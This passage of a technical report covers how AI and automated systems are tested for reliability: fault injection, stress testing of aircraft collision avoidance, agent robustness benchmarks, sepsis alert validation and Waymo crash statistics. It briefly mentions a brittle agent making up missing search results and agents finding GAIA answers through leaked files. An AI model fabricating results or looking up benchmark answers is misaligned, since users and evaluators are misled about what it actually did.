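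Some systems fail in ways that can be noticed without a separate detector. Thomas and colleagues also tested ORB-SLAM2, an older tracker that follows distinctive points from frame to frame. In 39 of 101 attempts with simulated damage, it returned no usable path. The two neural trackers always returned a path, but under the more realistic kinds of damage the position was often wrong by more than 100 metres. A robot that gets no position can stop or switch to another sensor, while one that gets a false position may drive on without detecting the failure. But ORB-SLAM2 produced nothing usable at any level of simulated snow tested, so a robot that relied on it could hardly work in snow.

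Whether abstaining helps depends on how good the fallback is. The hypothetical alert system from earlier handles 9,000 cases in clear weather and 1,000 in degraded conditions, and 2% of each group have the condition it is meant to detect. By itself, it misses 24 of those 200 cases. If a detector sends 80% of the degraded cases and 5% of the clear ones to a person, that person must review 1,250 cases. Of these, 25 have the condition, and the system would have missed about six. If the person catches 90% of the 25, the review prevents about three misses, or one for every 390 cases reviewed. It could also prevent up to 100 false alarms. But if the person catches fewer than about 77%, perhaps because they are looking at the same foggy picture, more cases will be missed than if the system had worked alone.

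Lohn points out that some systems have no safe way to abstain. A car without a steering wheel cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger, and has to swerve or stay on course whatever its cameras show. It could give more weight to radar when the camera image looks unfamiliar, though it would then depend on fewer sensors. Its developers still need to measure how often it makes the wrong choice on unfamiliar input, because a detector's accuracy at flagging such input doesn't measure that.

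## Experiments with injected faults and simulated failures

Fog and blur spoil a system's data even when all its parts work. The parts themselves can also fail: a pedestrian warning system depends on cameras, cables, clocks and software, each of which can go wrong in several ways. Testers can cause these failures on purpose, on a track or in a simulator, and record how the system responds.

### Listing what could fail

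Engineers often decide what to break by means of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team goes through the system part by part and writes a row for each way a part could fail. One row for a pedestrian warning might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part | Front camera |
| Failure mode | Keeps sending the same image |
| Cause | A software fault stops new images from replacing the old one |
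| Effect | A pedestrian who steps out after the freeze never appears, so the driver gets no warning |
| Detection signal | Successive images match in every pixel although the wheels are turning |
| Fallback | Within half a second, tell the driver that pedestrian warnings have stopped, and brake on radar alone |

The detection signal works because real camera images contain random noise, so two in a row almost never match exactly.

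The team then scores each row. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) scores how often the failure occurs, how severe its effects are and how likely it is to go undetected. Its occurrence scale runs from below 0.01% to above 5%, and its detection scale runs from a chance of less than 0.01% that the failure goes unnoticed to more than 20%. Teams commonly score each factor from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores. If the frozen camera scores 2 for occurrence, 9 for severity and 9 for difficulty of detection, the product is 162. A working check for identical images might cut the detection score to 2 and the product to 36.

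A nuisance can get a higher total than a fatal failure. A fatal failure with scores of 1, 10 and 3 gets 30 points, while a nuisance with scores of 6, 3 and 4 gets 72, so a team should review every severe row whatever its total. The analysis also takes a long time for a complex workflow, and it leaves out any failure that nobody on the team thinks of, which is a good reason to include people from several professions.

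AI agents need their own rows in the table. In Pan and colleagues' version for AI systems, an agent's software tool may fail because of a timeout or a changed interface. The signs of this are a jump in tool errors and unusually long sequences of actions. One control is a "circuit breaker", which stops the agent from calling the broken tool.

### Four faults to inject

Each row is a prediction about what will happen when the part fails. Fault injection tests the prediction by causing the failure deliberately.

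| Fault | How to inject it | A check that may catch it | What that check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen sensor | Repeat the last image or reading | Look for identical successive values | A freeze in only part of the image |
| Delayed or stale feed | Hold each message back for a set time | Compare its timestamp with the clock | Old data that carry a new timestamp |
| Corrupted value | Alter a number on its way to the system | Reject values outside a possible range | A wrong value within the range |
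| Tool timeout | Withhold the tool's reply | Count unanswered requests | Software that records "no reply" as "no results" |

A one-second delay in the images can remove most of the warning time before a crash. In AAA's track test, the cars travelled at 40 km/h, or about 11 metres per second, so images arriving one second late would show the dummy about 11 metres farther away than it was. The Honda Accord's daytime warning would then come about 0.6 seconds before impact instead of 1.6. Testers can lengthen the delay in steps, as they do with fog, to find when warnings stop being useful.

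If a hospital's laboratory feed stops at midnight, the evening's results stay on the screen, and a deteriorating patient may look stable until morning. An age limit on the data would catch this, but the right limit depends on the type of data, because a pulse reading is out of date within minutes and a blood group stays valid for years.

Testers who inject only obviously wrong values will overestimate how well a system handles corrupted data. If a patient's temperature of 39.4°C loses its decimal point, a range check will reject the resulting 394. But if one digit changes and the record shows 36.4, the value will pass the check and the record will no longer show a fever. Only a comparison with other data, such as earlier readings or a fast pulse, could reveal the error.

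Tool timeouts mainly affect AI agents. Rabanser and colleagues describe a research assistant whose web search fails partway through a task. A robust agent retries the search, switches to another search engine if necessary, and notes in its report that one source was unavailable. A brittle one may conclude that no results exist or make up the missing content.

Testing each part of a perception system separately is not enough, because faults that enter early spread to later stages, as *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) points out. If the camera image freezes on an empty road, even a pedestrian detector that works perfectly will report that the road is clear. Testers should therefore inject the fault at the sensor and record its effect at every later stage. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) suggests that checks on the final output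 are more useful for preventing accidents during operation, while checks on individual modules are more informative for designers and regulators.

### Scoring each run

A tester can sort the runs into four outcomes:

- **Correct continuation:** the system does its job despite the fault, for example because radar triggers the warning on time.
- **Timely handover:** the system reports the fault while the person still has time to take over.
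- **Late handover:** the report comes too late for that, or after the system has already given wrong advice.
- **Silent failure:** the output is wrong or missing, and nobody gets a report.

Testers need a numerical deadline for a timely message. Suppose the camera freezes five seconds before the car would reach a crossing pedestrian, and a driver needs three seconds to look up, see the pedestrian and brake. The message is timely if it arrives within two seconds of the freeze. The three-second figure should come from trials with drivers or from the warning times that regulators ask for, since a developer could make almost any system look safe by assuming very quick drivers.

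The tester should also inject the fault just before the system needs the affected part. If the camera freezes on an empty road and recovers before anyone steps out, the run will look like correct continuation even if the system never detected the fault. The same scene should be repeated with no fault for comparison. Fault-free runs also expose false handovers. A system that reported a fault every minute would rarely fail silently, but its drivers might soon ignore the warnings.

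Fault injection shows what happens after a fault but not how often faults occur. If cameras freeze once in 10,000 hours of driving and 5% of freezes end in silent failure, there will be one silent failure every 200,000 hours on average. The freeze rate has to come from records of use. Tests can estimate the share of freezes that end in silent failure, but 20 runs without one rule out only rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence.

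### Searching a simulator for the most likely failure

Testers can choose faults by hand when a part fails in only a few ways, but this is much harder when a failure depends on a sequence of events. For example, two pilots on converging paths may change their speed, climb rate and turn rate every second for most of a minute, and very few of the possible sequences end in a collision. Adaptive stress testing searches a simulator for the most likely failures.

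Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied this method to prototypes of ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems. They tested the version meant to replace TCAS, the system large airliners carry, rather than the unmanned-aircraft version with the neural networks described earlier. Both TCAS and its intended replacement tell pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision. A failure in these tests was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

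Near collisions are rare even in simulation. In a set of nearly six million simulated encounters, ACAS X had about 1.7 near collisions per 10,000 encounters and TCAS had 2.2. On another set, ACAS X issued about half as many alerts as TCAS.

The simulator moves forward one second at a time. At each step, the search program varies how the pilots fly when they are not following the system's advice. It then scores the whole encounter:

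Score with a near collision = Σ log *p*(manoeuvre) + a large bonus

Score without one = Σ log *p*(manoeuvre) − closest distance between the aircraft

Here *p* is the probability of each manoeuvre, according to a statistical model built from radar records of US air traffic. The distance penalty guides the search, because a miss by 200 feet scores better than a miss by 2,000, and the program can then try variations on the closer encounter. Once the program has found near collisions, the logarithms give the most probable one the highest score. Ten manoeuvres with a probability of 0.5 each have a joint probability of about 1 in 1,000. Nine ordinary manoeuvres at 0.9 and one extreme manoeuvre at 0.0001 have a joint probability of about 1 in 26,000, so the first sequence scores higher.

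The program learns from each simulation which early choices lead to high scores and spends more of its later simulations on those, while still trying neglected ones. Lee and colleagues had ACAS X only as a closed program and couldn't read its internal state, so they controlled the numbers that start the simulator's random-number generator. The same numbers reproduce the same encounter, so engineers can replay any failure.

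The search found near collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft and from 25 of 100 with three. In a comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation found none in the same computing time. The 18% is not a failure rate, because the researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble and the program then looked for manoeuvres that would cause it. Estimating the failure rate requires another method, such as importance sampling. The other 82 searches do not prove that those encounters were safe, since the program may have missed a failure.

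Most of the near collisions had several causes. In one, two aircraft were turning towards each other and swapped altitudes during the five seconds before the pilots responded. The pilot whom ACAS X had told to climb therefore began climbing from below the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed its advice, but the pilots' delay in responding left too little time to avoid the near collision.

With three aircraft, the search found a flaw in the design itself. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and then the same climb rate, so they converged without gaining any vertical separation. The development team already knew of this problem and was working on it, but the search found it independently, which is good evidence that the method can reveal real faults.

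Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side from 2,700 starting positions and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. They kept the ten best sequences from each position. ACAS X alone failed in 28 sequences from 10 starting positions, and TCAS alone failed in 39 sequences from 22 starting positions. It is probably better to compare the systems by the number of starting positions, because sequences from the same position may be variations on one encounter.

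In some encounters where only ACAS X failed, TCAS had alerted the pilots earlier. ACAS X waits longer to alert, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves pilots less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. Its designers could make it alert sooner, but it would then give more false alarms in ordinary traffic.

### Errors in the simulator

A search can find only failures that the simulator can produce. Lee and colleagues' simulated sensors had no noise, so the search couldn't find a near collision caused by a noisy reading. The simulated pilots always obeyed, exactly five seconds after the first instruction and usually three seconds after later ones, so the search couldn't test what happens when a pilot ignores the advice or takes eight seconds to react.

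Other simplifications make failures look more likely than they are. ACAS X warns pilots about nearby traffic before it tells them to manoeuvre, but the simulator left out the effect of these early warnings. In some of the near collisions, a pilot flying level suddenly climbed or dived towards an aircraft that was about to pass. Lee and colleagues thought such blunders were even rarer than their model predicted. In another case, it was unclear whether aircraft could ever reach the starting positions.

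The ranking of failures is less trustworthy than the failures themselves. If the model of pilot behaviour is wrong, the failure ranked most likely may not be the most likely, but it may still be possible. Engineers can replay it with different pilot response times and added sensor noise. If the near collision disappears when the pilot responds in four seconds instead of five, it deserves less weight.

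Flight tests can check some of these assumptions. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes two kinds. In developmental tests, crews fly a small number of scripted encounters in which the aircraft always stay safely apart. Operational tests use the system in everyday flying. For the airliner version of ACAS X, these tests lasted nine months and took it across the United States. Neither kind can safely recreate the near collisions from the search, so the evidence for those still depends on the simulator.

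### Faults and rephrasing in tests of AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues, whose robustness and consistency scores appear in the opening section, combined fault injection with several other tests. Their study, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

The agents were tested on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The study used 165 GAIA questions, which require browsing the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer service for an airline and succeeds only if the booking database ends up in the right state. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

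Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions, with deliberate randomness turned off where the model allowed it. The researchers then changed one thing at a time. In one test, a language model rephrased each task five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and fragments that real users produce. In another, tool calls failed with probability 0.2. In a third, the data arrived in a different format, with renamed fields or rewritten dates. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

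Robustness is again the success rate with the change divided by the rate without it, so an agent that falls from 70% to 63% scores 0.9. The ratio measures only the relative drop in success, so a poor agent can score very well. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the research group's own results page, an agent that completed 16.7% of its tasks scored a perfect 1.00 for robustness to faults.

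On the consistency score, (2*p* − 1)², four successes in five give (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and three in five give 0.04. The researchers average this over all the tasks. Two agents can therefore both succeed 80% of the time and have very different scores. One that completes four runs in five on every task scores 0.36. One that always completes the same 80% of tasks and never completes the rest scores 1, and its owner can simply keep it away from the tasks it fails. (An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to any task with mixed results. Four readers spotted the mistake.)

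The tracker's robustness scores show where agents are fragile:

| Change | Range across 15 models | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Tool faults | 0.81–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Different data formats | 0.82–1.00 | 0.96 |
| Rephrased instructions | 0.76–0.96 | 0.87 |

Most agents coped with faults and new formats, but the typical agent lost about 13% of its successes when the wording changed. Several models lost more on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because a customer-service task leaves an agent few possible actions, while a slightly different reading of an open question can lead it to run an entirely different web search.

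Some of that loss may come from the rephrasings, because a language model wrote them and may have dropped details. Rephrasing can also make a question easier. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a rephrased version already mentions France and Paris.

The good results for faults may also reflect how few faults reached the agent. In the published pseudocode, when the test program triggers a fault, it first retries the call itself up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time. If the experiment ran this way, the agent had to deal with a fault on about 2% of calls, not 20%. An agent that made ten calls would have had a 19% chance of meeting at least one such fault, compared with 89% at the full rate.

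Nine-tenths of those faults were also easy to notice, such as timeouts, server errors and refused connections. The rest were incomplete, malformed or empty replies. None of the listed faults was a believable but wrong number or an out-of-date record, so the study is weak evidence about the faults most likely to cause silent failures.

Overall reliability improved slightly over 24 months of model releases, mainly on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide rare but disastrous actions. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

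Recent models are noticeably better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But on GAIA they became no better at telling which of their answers were wrong, an ability users rely on to decide which answers to check.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They also tested each benchmark with a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and another scaffold might have given different results. Pan and colleagues cite fault-injection experiments on web traffic that support this concern, in which an agent's reliability depended on the surrounding software as well as the model. A language model judged the safety violations, and it can make mistakes. The choice of metrics is partly subjective, and switching off randomness may have made the agents look more consistent than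 they are in ordinary use.

Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model that never failed would be perfectly consistent, but reply that current models are far from that point and researchers keep creating harder benchmarks. Until then, two equally accurate models can differ greatly in consistency. If a model always fails on the same tasks, its developers can find the cause or add safeguards, which is much harder if the failures vary from run to run.

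The tracker's figures partly support the objection. Reliability generally rises with accuracy, from 0.69 for the least accurate model to between 0.84 and 0.87 for the six most accurate. Among those six, though, reliability does not rise with accuracy, which ranges from 66.5% to 80%. Greater capability seems to have improved reliability more among the weaker models than among the stronger ones.

The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton also fixed leaks that had let agents find GAIA's answers in a file or on websites. Such leaks could inflate robustness scores as well as accuracy, because an agent that looks up the answer may succeed however the question is worded. The tracker includes no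 models newer than May 2026, so it can't show whether reliability has caught up with accuracy in the stronger models released since then.

### Confirming a weakness found by searching

Engineers can replay a near collision found in a simulator to confirm that the simulated system fails in that encounter. A high failure rate in one group of cases needs more checking, because chance alone will make some groups look bad. Suppose a system fails in 10% of all cases, whatever the conditions, and a tester divides the results into 50 groups of 20. There is an 89% chance that at least one group will have a failure rate of 25% or more. If the tester then runs 20 new cases like those in that group, there is only a 4% chance of seeing such a high rate again.

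The tester needs new cases to test the claim because they chose the group for its bad results. Those results may be partly due to chance, and reusing them would count that chance as evidence for the claim. The same problem arises when a developer tries several designs on one benchmark and reports the best design's score.

In *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (August 2026), Xu, Sun and colleagues guard against both errors by splitting the tasks into two halves. On the first half, they choose the best method of organizing an agent's work and search for kinds of task where that method's advantage shrinks. The search can use only features known before the agent starts, such as the length of the request or the tools it needs. They then fix the choice and test it on the second half.

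The test used 80 τ-bench tasks and three ways of organizing an agent: a basic loop of reasoning and acting, a version that plans first and checks its work, and a version that asks for approval before irreversible actions. Each ran twice on every task, for a total of 480 runs. With the model Qwen3-8B, the planning version beat the basic one by 3.75 percentage points on the first 40 tasks, a difference of three successes in 80 runs. On the other 40 tasks, the two versions had the same success rate.

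The search for weak spots did no better when Xu and colleagues repeated it on resampled versions of the first 40 tasks to see whether it kept finding the same kind of task. They required a stability score of at least 0.60, but the highest was 0.37. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached only 0.27, and its results favoured a different way of organizing the agent. A developer who had stopped after the first half might have added a planning step with no benefit to fix a weakness that might not exist.

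The method gives each claim one of five verdicts: confirmed, not confirmed, no acceptable group found, too few suitable tasks in the second half to test the group, or abstention because the group's description is too unstable to reuse. The method confirmed no claims for either model.

To check that the method can confirm a real weakness, Xu and colleagues planted one in simulated data with 200 independent tasks. The method found and confirmed it only 64.6% of the time, even with five times as many tasks for confirmation as in the agent study. When there was no weakness, it raised a false alarm in fewer than 2% of trials. Running the same 40 tasks again would not improve detection enough, because repeated runs of a task are not independent evidence about other tasks.

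Failing to confirm a suspected fault is weak evidence that a system is sound. If a search suggests that a car fails to detect children on wet roads, and a second dataset contains only a few examples of that situation, the developer should stage more with a dummy on a wet track. The expense is small compared with the harm that could result if the suspicion is right.

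## What records from deployed systems show

Records of real use cover whatever patients or roads a system encounters, including conditions that testers didn't think to include on a track or in a simulator.

In external validation, researchers test a finished model on data from a different place or time than the data used to build it. This can reveal that the model relies on patterns specific to one hospital, such as which tests its doctors order first. In a silent trial, the system runs on live data but nobody sees its output. This can expose problems that don't appear in stored data, such as a laboratory result that arrives two hours after its official timestamp, and it shows how many alerts staff would receive. Continuous monitoring starts once people act on the output. It can catch later changes, such as a new kind of patient or a faulty software update.

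### A sepsis alert at a new hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital records software, offers a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using it when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers counted an alert whenever a score reached 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

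| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, even though it flagged 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic had reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues measured 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

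Much of the gap comes from how each side defined sepsis and its starting time. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. But a doctor who suspects sepsis may order tests before intervening, and those orders and results can raise the model's score. The model then gets credit for predicting sepsis that the doctor already suspected. The Michigan researchers left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to hospitals or patients, though he did not think Epic had miscalculated.

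A later study supports this explanation. The model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis received tests or treatment, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions*.

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company said the researchers had not tuned the model first and had picked a low threshold. A low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Raising the threshold would therefore address the complaint about false alarms, but it can only increase the share of cases missed, and it wouldn't change the area under the curve. Epic's point about tuning is stronger, because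 retraining a model on local patients can change which of them it ranks as most at risk.

Both sides also cite the same 183 patients, who had sepsis, did not get antibiotics in time and would have triggered an alert. The researchers considered catching this extra 7% of cases a small gain. Epic replied that staff might otherwise have missed these patients. Staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients to find each of them, so the alert's value depends on how long an assessment takes and how often an earlier warning changes the outcome.

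### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022, a different type of model that hospitals can retrain on their own past patients. By August 2025, organizations running 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 organizations still used the first version.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, starting when each one switched on the new version. All four had retrained the model. For each site, the researchers chose the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

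| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The first version of Epic's sepsis model, scoring the same patients as the second, had areas under the curve of 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The second version did better at every site. All four sites had retrained it, as Epic recommended, so the study can't separate the effect of retraining from that of the new design.

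No single threshold would have worked everywhere. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and probably far fewer. MetroHealth had the best area under the curve, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. During a patient's first hour, the model cannot give a reliable score until a blood count comes back, so the researchers excluded anyone who met the definition of sepsis before that result. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. Counting them as missed would reduce sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

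The results also depend on whether researchers evaluate the model by patient or by individual prediction. A study of the second version, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), reports an area under the curve of 0.86 by patient but 0.62 by prediction. Evaluation by patient typically uses the highest score of the whole stay, so a high score days before the illness can count as a success, even though a nurse needs to know what an alert means when it appears. At the four health systems, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce their number but would not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

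### How often accuracy falls at new sites

The first Epic model's area under the curve ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests. It did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, also attributes the variation to differences in medical practice and in the quality of hospitals' data.

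One model's history can't show how common the problem is. In 2022 Alice Yu, Bahram Mohajer and John Eng reviewed tests of 86 deep-learning programs that read medical images, and found that 81% performed worse on outside data. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance fell by at least 0.05 for 49% of the programs and by at least 0.10 for 24%. The 81% figure overstates the problem, because even a program that worked equally well everywhere would show a small drop about half the time by chance. Chance is less likely to explain a drop of 0.10. The review covers only published tests of image-reading programs, so the share could be higher or lower for alerts like Epic's.

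### Why hospitals run silent trials

Once staff act on a system's alerts, the alerts can change the records that researchers later use to judge it. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as a case only if the records showed organ dysfunction, a laboratory culture to look for infection, and at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert could lead a doctor to order the culture and the antibiotics, which would make the alert more likely to count as correct. An alert can also look wrong if it leads to early treatment that prevents organ dysfunction, because the patient then never meets the definition of sepsis.

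A silent trial avoids both problems because nobody responds to the output. At the four health systems, the first version ran silently while the second sent real alerts, so any effect of alerts on the records would have favoured the second. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts to care for patients. The researchers report that recorded sepsis rates did not change significantly after the switch and that the hospitals kept the same procedures for responding to alerts, which is somewhat reassuring.

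A hospital with no existing alert can run a silent trial without taking anything away from its patients. But the trial won't show whether nurses would respond to alerts, or keep responding after a month of false alarms.

### Incident counts and exposure

A hospital knows how many patients its model scored, but a list of crashes or complaints usually doesn't include how much the system was used. Without that information, raw counts can mislead. In the California figures in the opening section, the company with the most disengagements had the fewest per mile.

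Crash rates also have to count the same thing to be comparable. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, gives an example on its safety data page. Two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. US police records for 2022 show 1.9 crashes per million miles and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company that counts its own crashed cars should use the second figure for comparison, because the first would make its cars look much worse than they are.

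Exposure matters for trends as well. Pan and colleagues used those California records to ask whether the four self-driving companies improved between December 2017 and November 2019. The records contain 479 disengagements. For each company, the model is:

Expected disengagements in a month = miles driven that month × exp(*α* + *β* × month number)

Here *α* sets the company's starting rate of disengagements per mile, and *β* sets how fast that rate changes. If a company doubles its mileage, the predicted number of disengagements also doubles, so the increase does not count as a decline in reliability. A negative *β* means the rate is falling.

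For Waymo, *β* was −0.021, or about 2% fewer disengagements per mile each month. At that rate, disengagements per mile would fall by nearly 40% over two years. The basic version of the model assumes that disengagements occur independently, so the variance of the monthly counts equals their average. A company that averages nine a month, for example, would have a standard deviation of three. On that assumption, the standard error of Waymo's *β* was 0.011. This put the trend almost two standard errors below zero, close to the usual threshold of two for treating a trend as real.

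But Waymo's counts had about twice the variance that the model assumes. Disengagements may have clustered in some months because of a difficult route or a change in the fleet. Pan and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying the standard error by the square root of 2.03, which raised it to 0.016. They made the same correction for the other companies:

| Company | Estimated monthly change in disengagements per mile | 95% interval |
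|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo's interval now clearly includes zero, so Pan and colleagues advise continuing to monitor it without claiming progress. Waymo may still have improved, since the data are also compatible with a 5% improvement every month. Rates clearly fell at Cruise and Pony AI. However, a company could lower its rate by moving its cars to easier roads, and the model would give the same result as if the software had improved.

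### Driverless cars and human drivers

Researchers can't count driver takeovers in a driverless car, so they compare crashes instead. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compared crashes over about 50 million miles by driverless Waymo cars with crashes over 222 billion miles by human drivers. Both groups drove in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024.

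The main difficulty was deciding which crashes to count. Federal rules then required companies to report any physical contact, however slight, but people often don't report minor crashes to the police. The researchers read the companies' descriptions and kept only the incidents they judged a reasonable person would have reported. That left 64 of the 372 incidents involving driverless Waymo cars.

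The result depends on which incidents are counted. Counting all 372 would give Waymo a rate of 7.4 per million miles, above the human rate of 4.06. Counting only the 64 that the researchers included gives 1.28, which is 68% below the human rate. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 139 of the other 308 incidents. That seems unlikely, because they kept doubtful cases in the count. Across all the companies, reports mentioned police involvement in 16% of the excluded incidents. If 16% of Waymo's 308 had belonged in the count, its rate would still be about 44% below the human rate.

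Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate, and private property such as car parks. Nobody had mileage figures by weather or light, so the study can't give separate crash rates for rain or darkness. About 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, but this may only mean that taxis do more of their driving at night. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower than human drivers', partly because nearly half of its crashed cars were empty.

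Waymo's own, more recent figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, again without freeways. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (about three instead of 58). The second figure combines deaths with serious injuries, so it can't be compared with RAND's requirement of 275 million miles without a death.

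The human side of Waymo's comparison is also partly an estimate. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo raises the rate by almost half to account for unreported crashes, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. These adjustments are reasonable in principle, but they make the result harder to check. Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers in both comparisons, 76% fewer by Teoh and colleagues' figures and 90% fewer by Waymo's.

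Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) calls the IIHS study some of the strongest evidence yet that driverless cars can be safer than human drivers. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that human drivers are too low a standard for comparison. It also says that the smaller advantage in San Francisco may reflect inconsistent reporting of crashes to the police. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers.

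Teoh and colleagues accept much of this, noting that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it doesn't make a car "safe". A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be fairer to people who drive well, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says the cars are safer "on a limited scale". The finding applies only to Waymo because no other operator published enough mileage data to calculate a rate.

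### Performance that drifts

A system can pass every test before release and get worse later because its surroundings change. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that daily alerts from the first Epic model rose by 43% at the 24 hospitals in 2020, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled.

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients, and COVID-19 can cause a fever and fast breathing, as sepsis does. The alert count alone can't show whether the model had become less accurate, because more of the remaining patients may really have been deteriorating. To find out, a hospital would have to check a sample of flagged and unflagged patients.

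Hospitals can monitor a model's input data, its alerts, or its accuracy. They can see a change in the input data or alerts on the same day, but measuring accuracy takes longer because someone has to establish each patient's diagnosis. Accuracy can also fall while the alert rate stays the same, for example if a new treatment changes what a laboratory value means.

Any monitoring rule must trade false alarms against delay in detecting real changes. Suppose a hospital's sepsis model normally flags 18% of patients, and the weekly figure varies randomly with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The hospital wants to know if the underlying rate rises.

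| Rule for raising an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average delay if the rate rises to 22% | Average delay if it rises to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly figure above 22% | 44 weeks | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Weekly figure above 24% | 14 years | 6 weeks | 44 weeks |

At one false alarm per model every 44 weeks, a hospital that monitors 40 models this way would investigate almost one false alarm a week. The stricter rule could leave a small change unnoticed for most of a year.

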